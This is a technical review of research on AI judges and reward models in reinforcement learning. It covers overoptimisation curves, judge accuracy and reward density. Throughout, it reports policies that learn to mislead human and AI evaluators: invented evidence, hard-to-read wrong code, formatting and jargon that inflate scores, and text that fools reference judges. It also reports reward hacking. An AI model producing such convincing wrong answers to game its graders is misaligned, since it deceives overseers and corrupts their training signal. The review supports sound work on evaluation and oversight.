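In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two tasks with known answers: two-choice questions about long stories, and programming problems. For the stories, a reward model scored the policy's choice and its argument for that choice. One version learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and another from general chat preferences. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study.

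Afterwards, 35 people judged the answers about stories, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
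| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the answers were right. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. The policy's arguments had become more consistent, its invented evidence more believable, and its wrong programs harder to read. Policies trained on the true answers became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

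In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this result applies to ordinary training. They found that the code cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the policy couldn't have worked out the answer and had to guess. The reward model never saw the story, so it could grade only how plausible an answer sounded.

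Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the reward model the full story, and replaced the policy with the newer Llama 3.1. According to their post for ICLR Blogposts, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new policy but cut its stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. The objection to the programming results is milder, because the code cut off about a third of those prompts.

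In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers cut long texts too. They also argue that people with limited time can't check a long article, so a reward model without the story is a realistic stand-in. That may be fair for some kinds of human feedback, but they are conceding that the effect depends on what the grader can check. The rerun also suggests this. When the reward model could compare an answer with the story, correct answers earned more reward than ones that only sounded correct, and the policy learned to give correct answers.

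### How accurate does a judge have to be?

Judges do much better when they have a reference answer to check against. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench* from 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, half right and half wrong, and asked language models to tell which were which.

| Judge | Accuracy with a reference answer | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
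| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 55.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. Without a reference answer, the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored about six points higher than the one with 4 billion. Giving the smaller model the reference answer raised its score by almost 18 points.

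Yan and colleagues also used some of these judges, with access to reference answers, to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in mathematics. Training with Qwen3-4B or gpt-oss-20b (94.8% accurate) as the judge produced clear gains. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse, while those with 92% or more improved it.

Half of the answers in the test were right, so J equals twice the accuracy minus 1, which is 0.62 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.22 for Llama-3.2-3B. Random errors at those levels should have slowed learning rather than reversed it. The weaker judges probably either made mistakes that followed a pattern or did worse on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's.

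The two figures shouldn't serve as general thresholds, because the experiment trained one small policy and included no judge with accuracy between 81% and 92%. A judge's score also depends on which answers the benchmark contains. The open model gpt-oss-120b was 95.9% accurate on the main set but 87.9% accurate on 1,000 answers on which five other judges had disagreed. About 71% of those answers were wrong.

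High overall accuracy can also hide a few errors that matter a great deal. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes a judge that rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then declined to name 98% of such capitals in new questions. When Yue and Vance changed only those twelve verdicts by hand, the refusal rate went from 5% to 90%. The model could still name the capitals, getting 94% of them right when it couldn't reply "I don't know".

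By contrast, when the judge rewarded an individual false fact, the model memorised it for that question and the error didn't spread. A convincing wrong answer is therefore more dangerous when the model can convince the judge the same way on other questions.

### When the judge has the answer in front of it

A judge can have the reference answer and still accept wrong ones. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found an example by accident while training four models with four mixtures of rewards. One of the 16 runs trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o comparing each answer with the reference. GPT-4o also graded the model on SimpleQA, a different set of factual questions used only for testing. After about 400 steps, the model's SimpleQA score jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

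The policy's factual knowledge did not improve during training. At the end, Su checked whether each of the policy's answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions contained the reference answer or its main words.

| Policy | GPT-4o marked correct | Contained the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% |

Both columns are shares of all 150 answers, so GPT-4o accepted about 47 of the trained policy's answers. Of those, 85% didn't contain the reference. Word matching is a crude test, but it would have to miss dozens of correct paraphrases to explain a gap that size. Su doesn't explain why the judged score on this sample is so much lower than the 95% in the training curve.

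GPT-4o's grading was also consistent. Over five repeat gradings, the score averaged 33.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. But the presentation had changed, and the policy now wrote longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections of invented background. When Su asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from other runs without changing their content, their scores rose by 7 to 13 points. Some of that rise could come from GPT-4o correcting answers as it reformatted them, since Su gives no match rates for the reformatted versions.

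This case is closer to the preference for markdown than to a mistake that the judge can't find. GPT-4o only had to compare two short answers, and the formatting still swayed it. Su later switched to much shorter grading instructions and hasn't seen the problem since, but it had occurred in only one of 16 runs with the old ones. At that rate, Su would need about 46 clean runs in a row before the chance of getting them by luck fell to about 5%.

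### Misleading the reference judge too

Su caught the problem with a word match, not with another judge. Researchers studying open-ended tasks usually have no such check, so they compare the training score with the score from a more trusted judge. The gap between the two is

training score − reference score = (answers that only the training judge accepts) − (answers that only the reference judge accepts)

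where both terms are shares of all answers. Wrong answers that both judges accept raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged. If 30 answers in every 100 are of this kind and the judges agree on the rest, the gap is zero, although both scores are 30 points too high.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how this can happen. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 examples. Some of these smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score straight away. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, reasoned in writing first. These reasoning judges learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning on its scores.

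Liu and colleagues then used each judge as the reward for three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and tested them on 1,000 new instructions.

Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell steeply. Larger training judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

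With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Anyone looking only at the two scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B consistently failed to do what users asked and wrote text that misled the judge into giving it a high score. The same text also misled the reference judge, even after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions several times to warn about this specific pattern.

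The deception also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and not far behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but it scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both. The policies trained from the two Qwen models didn't do as well.

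Further experiments varied how the judges learned and how much they reasoned. The table reports agreement using a standard statistic, where 100 would mean that a judge always matched the reference judge.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell steeply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell steeply |
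| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Similar decline |
| 8B, short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Severe exploitation |
| 8B, medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning on average |
| 8B, long reasoning (about 982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The second and last judges agreed with the reference judge about equally often but had opposite effects in training, so a test on fixed answers was again a poor predictor of a judge's effect.

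Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be effective. But a judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning may also pick up its blind spots, so a policy that learns to mislead one will mislead the other as well. The other judges had weaknesses of their own, and the reference judge could detect when a policy exploited them. This could also explain the result, and it would mean that imitation made exploitation harder to detect without making it less common.

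That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 hadn't taught any of the judges and was also fooled by similar text. But OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b. A test with judges from other developers, or with people, would show how widely such text deceives.

### Why a panel of judges adds so little

One remedy is to take a majority vote among judges from different developers, which would be far more reliable than any single judge if their mistakes were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people.

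The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine judges are worth nine votes. If all the judges make the same mistakes, φ is 1 and they are worth one. Kohli measured 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

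The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. On two similar sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Some of those errors may have been reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs on which people disagree. If nine judges gave the same defensible minority answer, they would appear to share a mistake. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, when the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models provide 3.51 effective votes and finds that changing the model family, the prompt or the random seed doesn't eliminate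 the shared errors. Using different models still helps somewhat, since the errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

Those figures come from fixed sets of answers. Training makes the problem worse, because a policy that needs every judge's approval can exploit only the errors that all the judges share.

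*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested judges on answers from a policy that had trained on a model's own verdicts. An answer-matching check hidden from the judges showed that the policy's errors had become more convincing but its answers had not become more accurate. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three did, still passed 55% of the wrong answers. A measure of how well the panel separated right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.31 to 0.09. Using the panel as the training reward didn't help either.

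Panel-based measurements of exploitation are therefore probably too low. These include the rates for weak and strong rubric judges, where a mark counted as undeserved only if three frontier models all rejected it.

### What better judges improve

Better judges reduce exploitation, as the strong rubric judge and Liu and colleagues' larger judges showed. Reasoning also makes a judge less sensitive to irrelevant features. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, adding distractions such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer or a made-up identity for an answer's author. The 4B judge's verdicts stayed the same about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without. Verdicts changed most often when the worse answer was padded, staying the same 83.5% of the time with reasoning and 73.9% without.

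Accuracy is the more relevant result for convincing wrong answers. On pairs of answers to reasoning problems, the 4B judge picked the right one 77.1% of the time without reasoning and 96.1% with it. A judge that reasons can work through the problem itself, so it doesn't have to rely only on how an answer looks. Reasoning took only about 2.5 times the original computation on these problems. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead took almost nine times the original computation and raised accuracy only to 79.2%.

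The benefit of reasoning depends on whether the judge can do the task. Even with reasoning, the 0.6B model scored below 50% on difficult chat questions and on safety questions, no better than guessing. As policies take on harder problems, larger judges can also become unable to tell whether an argument's conclusion is true, even when they can follow the argument.

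## When is faster learning worth the bias?

Even a good judge adds some bias to the reward, so using one is worthwhile only if the policy learns enough from the extra detail to outweigh that bias. Developers can measure the gain in learning, which is often smaller than they might expect from the increase in feedback.

### What a denser reward adds

GRPO can learn from a group of attempts only if their rewards differ. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* counts how often that happens. The policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rewrote each question eight times for a search system. The binary reward was 1 if a passage containing the answer appeared among the top results. The dense reward was higher when such passages ranked higher and when the search found several of them, and lower when the rewrite dropped the question's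 words. A third reward added a judge's marks on four criteria drawn from experts' explanations.

| Method | Usable groups | Recall, top 3 | Recall, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question left unchanged | | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Rewriting by prompting alone | | 67.9% | 80.6% |
| Training on the binary reward | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Training on the dense reward | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Training on the dense reward and the judge's marks | 44.6% | 74.0% | 83.9% |

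The shares of usable groups describe the policy before training. All eight rewrites failed in about 18% of groups, so all eight must have succeeded in roughly 75%. The binary reward was uninformative here mostly because the questions were too easy.

A denser reward alone didn't improve retrieval. It made six times as many groups usable, but the trained policy did no better than leaving the question unchanged, and did slightly worse in the top ten results. The policy may have learned to change less, since the reward favoured keeping the original words. Adding the judge's marks increased the share of usable groups by only about three percentage points but raised recall by about two points. That gain must have come mainly from what the judge measured rather than from the extra density. It is also larger than chance would explain, because the sampling error with 9,000 test questions is about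 half a point.

Dai, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between feedback and performance in *RubricSearch*. They trained an agent to answer questions about images by searching the web. One version rewarded only a correct final answer. The other used questions that also asked for the intermediate facts, with a rubric criterion for each fact. The second version raised the share of usable groups from 36.5% to 57.7%, but it raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by only 2.1 points. They changed the questions along with the reward, so even that gain may not come entirely from denser feedback.

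A reward may not need many levels to provide most of the benefit. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, trained a shop's customer-service agent, Qwen3-14B, whose task was to make the right changes to a database. The binary reward recorded success or failure, and the dense one measured how much of the database ended up correct. A third version rounded the dense reward to 0, 0.5 or 1. On new tasks, the share of required conditions that the agent met was:

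- 52.2% before training
- 48.4% with the binary reward
- 56.3% with the dense reward
- 56.0% with three levels

The three-level reward kept 96% of the dense reward's lead over the binary one. Each figure is an average over five runs of a single update. Every reward scored the same attempts within a run, so the comparison is fair. However, later updates might change the ranking, and the size of the dense reward's lead is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 14.9 points.

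A program, not an AI judge, measured progress in this experiment. If the result also holds for AI judges, developers could round judges' scores too. Rounding would usually erase a difference as small as that between 0.50 and 0.51, so it wouldn't determine an update. Ranking the scores keeps such differences, and it failed to remove the hidden animal preferences.

Changing how often the policy succeeds can also produce more usable groups. With eight attempts per group, 99% of groups contain both successes and failures if the success rate is 50%, compared with 90% at a success rate of 25%, 34% at 5% and 8% at 1%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moved groups towards 50% without a judge. If one or two of eight attempts succeeded, the policy made new attempts from partway through a successful one. If six or seven succeeded, it restarted from partway through a failed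 one. Training adjusted only the newly written part.

On software repairs checked by unit tests, the method roughly matched the best score of ordinary training, and did so 2.01 times faster with Qwen3-14B and 1.55 times faster with Qwen3-32B. These comparisons don't include repeat training runs. The method needs at least one successful attempt at a question, so it can't help when every attempt fails.

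### Trading bias against noise

A simple calculation shows when a biased judge is more informative than an accurate check. Take the earlier judge that overrates answers opening with a summary by 0.1 and whose scores also vary at random by 0.3. Suppose a developer uses it to estimate how good such answers really are. The expected squared error after n answers is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise divided by n:

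judge: 0.1² + 0.3²/n = 0.01 + 0.09/n

An outcome check has no bias, but it returns only 0 or 1. If half of the answers are right, its results have a standard deviation of 0.5:

check: 0.5²/n = 0.25/n

The two errors are equal when 0.16/n = 0.01, which gives n = 16. The judge's estimate is better than the check's only when there are fewer than 16 answers.

Checks are often too expensive to run on every answer. If the developer can check only one in ten, the check's error becomes 2.5/n, which equals the judge's error when 2.41/n = 0.01, or n = 241.

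| Answers | Judge's error | Check on every answer | Check on one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0190 | 0.0250 | 0.2500 |
| 16 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.1563 |
| 100 | 0.0109 | 0.0025 | 0.0250 |
| 241 | 0.0104 | 0.0010 | 0.0104 |
| 1,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0003 | 0.0025 |

Halving the judge's bias roughly quadruples these break-even points, to 64 and 964.

A training run that grades 100,000 answers doesn't necessarily favour the check, because n counts only the answers that bear on one lesson. Nearly every answer provides evidence about opening with a summary, so the harm from a judge's bias towards summaries soon outweighs the benefit of its lower noise. Only a few dozen answers may bear on how to solve one kind of integral, so the model could learn that better from the judge.

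The calculation also treats the bias as fixed, but training makes overrated answers more common and may lead the policy to answers that the judge overrates even more. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as growth in the average bias of the policy's answers during training. If the bias rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the break-even points fall from 16 to about 2 and from 241 to about 27, so a judge that was the better choice at the start of a run can become the worse one.

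### Gao's curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured what happens as a policy keeps optimising an imperfect reward. They needed far more labels than people could supply, so they replaced human judgement with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a GPT-3 policy against the smaller models.

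They measured how far the policy had moved using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become since the start. Its square root is the distance d. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of n answers. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and then fell, and simple formulas fitted the curves well:

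reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constant α reflects how much the policy gains early on, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce those gains.

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is

dR/dd = α − β ln d − β

which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. The same calculation for best-of-n sampling gives α − 2βd = 0. The results are:

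| | Reinforcement learning | Best of n |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | e^(α/β − 1) | α/(2β) |
| Gain at the peak | β × e^(α/β − 1) | α²/(4β) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2.72 times the peak distance | 2 times the peak distance |

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gain under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5 and falls to zero when d reaches 12.2. With β = 0.3, the gain peaks at 3.09 when d is 10.3. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training.

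Random errors alone wouldn't produce this peak. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then a rise of 1 in the score means an average rise in quality of

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If true quality and the score's error have equal variances, only half of every rise in the score is real improvement, but quality never falls in this case. When quality does fall, Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length even when more length no longer helps.

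Developers might try two remedies, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy or a larger policy. The penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy, so it worked like stopping early. When the policy grew from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at nearly the same distance.

The formulas describe one set of GPT-3 models, and the reinforcement learning curve can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The gold reward was itself a model's score, so the curves measure only the loss from departing from that model, not how its preferences differ from people's.

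### What later work confirms and revises

The same rise and fall also occurs with quite different training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. Training against rubric judges produces the same pattern, including with the weak judge whose policy's score from the three-model panel declined. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the trusted score peaked around step 240, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

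Later work gives less reason to trust distance as a measure of risk. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a policy trained on legal questions answered 50.0% of test questions correctly at step 15 but 33.3% at step 45, while its training reward rose. Its KL divergence was still only about 0.007, a distance of 0.09. That test had only 84 questions, but in a larger test after training, 141 of 320 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also gained citations, legal jargon and about 86 words each. A policy can add such features with very little change to its probabilities.

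*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also reports that similar distances coincided with severe overoptimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model but no immediate collapse in models of 1 and 6.9 billion. Gao and colleagues had warned that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour a lot, so limiting distance doesn't guarantee safety.

Their study also left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

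gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, p is the chance that any given answer in their model is relevant to a new prompt, and σ here is the standard deviation of true quality. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise the limit and only increases the risk of exploiting errors.

More data raises the limit slowly. If p is 0.1, the logarithm is 7.6 for 10,000 comparisons and 11.0 for 300,000, so thirty times as much data raises the possible gain by only 20%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference, this form explained 97–99% of the variation in the gains. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so the policy could not learn new ways to exploit the reward model.

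A judge's accuracy doesn't reliably show how long it will remain useful. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to compare short stories, then used them to train policies with a version of DPO that keeps generating new pairs. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on fixed pairs of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies they trained reached a lower peak rating from the reference judge.

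One reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the reference judge on 83.2% of fixed pairs, up from 60.0% before its own training. The policy trained with it reached a rating of 803 (on a scale like that for chess players) but had dropped to 501 by step 460. At that step, the policy trained with the original, less accurate version of the judge was rated 542. The more accurate judge would therefore have been the better choice for a short run, but not for one of 460 steps.

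These results seem to contradict those of Liu and colleagues, whose reasoning judges trained the policies with the highest reference scores. However, the reference judge used by Liu and colleagues reasoned, while the one used by Raychev and colleagues gave immediate verdicts. In both studies, the more successful training judges worked the same way as the reference judge and might have shared its blind spots. Raychev and colleagues also trained their two kinds of judge by different methods, and a limited check with another reference judge was inconclusive. Their finding that larger judges trained better policies agrees with the 2022 results and is easier to accept.

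### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still make training slow. For example, two reward models might put eight answers in the same, correct order, but one scores them from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other from 0.50 to 0.51. An optimiser that uses the raw scores will make much smaller updates with the second, because the scores of the best and worst answers differ by only 0.01.

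Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount has a lower limit that grows as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the reward variance measures how widely the scores of the policy's own answers are spread. Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises that limit tenfold, however accurate the scores are. The spread also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate the answers of one policy well and give almost the same score to every answer from another, so no reward model is the best teacher for all policies.

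They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, with a public reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its preferences, using different proportions of answers from the policy itself. They also made a version of the true reward that kept its rankings but squeezed the scores together. These are four of the seven rewards, all adjusted to a common overall scale:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
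|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained on the squeezed reward improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate rewards. For the first two passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the policies that used imperfect models stopped improving sooner, and some got worse. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation partly reflects the choice of rewards, since two of the seven were perfectly accurate but had low variance. An average of variance and accuracy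 correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

The table also suggests why standard benchmarks mislead. The reward model trained on other answers judged those answers better but the policy's answers worse, and Razin and colleagues found that such models trained policies poorly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved the policy. Accuracy on prompts like those in training was a better predictor of that improvement.

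A pass-or-fail check is an accurate reward, but its variance depends on how often the policy succeeds. If the success rate is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.048 at 5% and 0.010 at 1%. On hard questions, a policy can therefore learn more slowly from a check than from a judge that makes more mistakes but distinguishes between failed attempts.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which evens out the size of the updates, but small errors can still determine an update's direction when scores are tightly bunched. Suppose a judge's scores contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If real differences in quality spread the scores by a standard deviation of 0.2, the part of each advantage that reflects quality is 89% of what it would be without noise, but this falls to 20% if they spread the scores by only 0.02.

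Reward variance is useful only if it comes from differences in answer quality. Razin and colleagues also tested public reward models, and the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in training reward but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. *ReDit* (2025) reports that adding random noise to rewards speeds up training by raising their variance. Noise can let an optimiser update the policy when rewards are tied, but it adds no information about which answer is better.

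### Conditions that favour a judge or a check

A judge is better suited to short runs, because the policy learns faster and has little time to find the judge's errors. But no particular number of steps is safe. The decline began around step 240 in the medical rubric run and before step 45 in the legal one. A developer who plans a long run with a judge needs a more trusted score to tell when the policy has passed its peak, and can then keep the version from the peak.

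When the policy succeeds on between a quarter and three-quarters of its attempts, a pass-or-fail check makes at least 90% of groups of eight usable. A judge then adds little unless the developer cares about more than the final result. At a success rate of 5%, only about a third of groups are usable, so a judge could add much more, but its scores would determine the whole update whenever all eight attempts were wrong. Sampling more attempts is one way to avoid that. At the same success rate, 96% of groups of 64 would be usable, but this would require generating eight times as many answers.

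When the policy rarely succeeds, another option is partial credit that a program can calculate, such as the share of tests passed. This credit has to measure real progress, as the database reward did. The partial credit in *Physics-R1* went largely to presentation, and on most benchmarks it improved the policy less than a pass-or-fail reward did.

The fewer answers a developer can check, the longer a judge remains the better source of feedback. In the earlier calculation, the break-even point was 16 answers when the developer checked every answer and 241 when they checked one in ten. If they checked one in a hundred, it would be about 2,500. For advice or fiction, there may be no way to check answers, so the developer can only choose between judges.

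The last condition is how easily the policy can produce the features that the judge overrates. Headings, extra length and a confident tone are easy to add to almost any answer, so even a slight bias toward them can spread through a long run. Errors specific to one problem do less damage, as with the leaky unit tests. A developer can get an early indication by sampling a few hundred answers from the untrained policy and comparing the judge's scores with trusted ones. If the overrated answers share a feature that the policy already produces fairly often, the judge is suitable only for a short run, however accurate it is overall.

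## How can a few ground-truth checks correct dense feedback?

A developer who can't check every answer may still be able to check some, and can use those checks to limit how much bias a model learns from an AI judge. An older method adds frequent guidance to a sparse reward and provably leaves the goal unchanged, even if the guidance is poor.

### Guidance that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state of a task a potential, a number for how promising it looks. When a model writes an answer, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Moving from a state s to the next state s′ earns an extra reward of

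F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less (or equals 1 if they all count in full). Adding F never changes which policy is best, while extra rewards of other kinds may.

Suppose an answer has three steps and γ is 1. The extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Every attempt starts from the same prompt, s₀, so if every finished answer has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the policy writes.

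The next table uses a judge's rating of the unfinished work as the potential, starting from 0.3 for the prompt alone.

| | Wrong but polished | Right but terse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's ratings after steps 1 and 2 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Outcome reward | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome reward plus the raw ratings | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Shaping rewards for the three steps | +0.3, +0.3, −0.9 | −0.2, +0.2, −0.3 |
| Outcome reward plus shaping | −0.3 | 0.7 |

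The raw ratings give the policy more reward for writing the polished wrong answer. Shaping cancels that answer's high ratings at the last step, so the right answer's total reward stays exactly 1 higher.

The cancellation also removes the incentive to pad. If the policy splits its first step into five, the potential still rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but in smaller increments. Raw step scores would reward each extra step. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, describes an agent that learned to drive in circles. A reward for approaching a goal can have this effect if moving away carries no penalty, because the agent collects the reward again on every lap. With a potential, the loss from moving away cancels the gain from approaching, so a full lap adds no reward.

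The same cancellation makes shaping useless to GRPO when it scores whole answers. All eight attempts get the same −0.3, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean, so eight wrong answers are still tied. Shaping is more useful to optimisers that learn from each step's reward as it arrives. A misleading potential can still slow their learning, though, because the guarantee covers the best possible policy, not the one that a finite run reaches.

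### Why scores alone can't expose a biased judge

Most developers who add a judge's score to the reward want it to affect which answers get the highest reward, so they need to know when the score is wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that, without further assumptions, a policy can't learn from the rewards alone which of them are wrong.

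Their argument pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose a judge gives confident answers 0.9 and cautious ones 0.3. In one world, those scores are correct. In the other, the true values are 0.1 and 0.7, and the judge's errors happen to produce the same scores. The policy receives the same scores in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Each answer's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so the more true reward the policy collects in one world, the less it collects in the other. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy chosen with knowledge of the true rewards. The theorem is that if any pattern of errors is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have.

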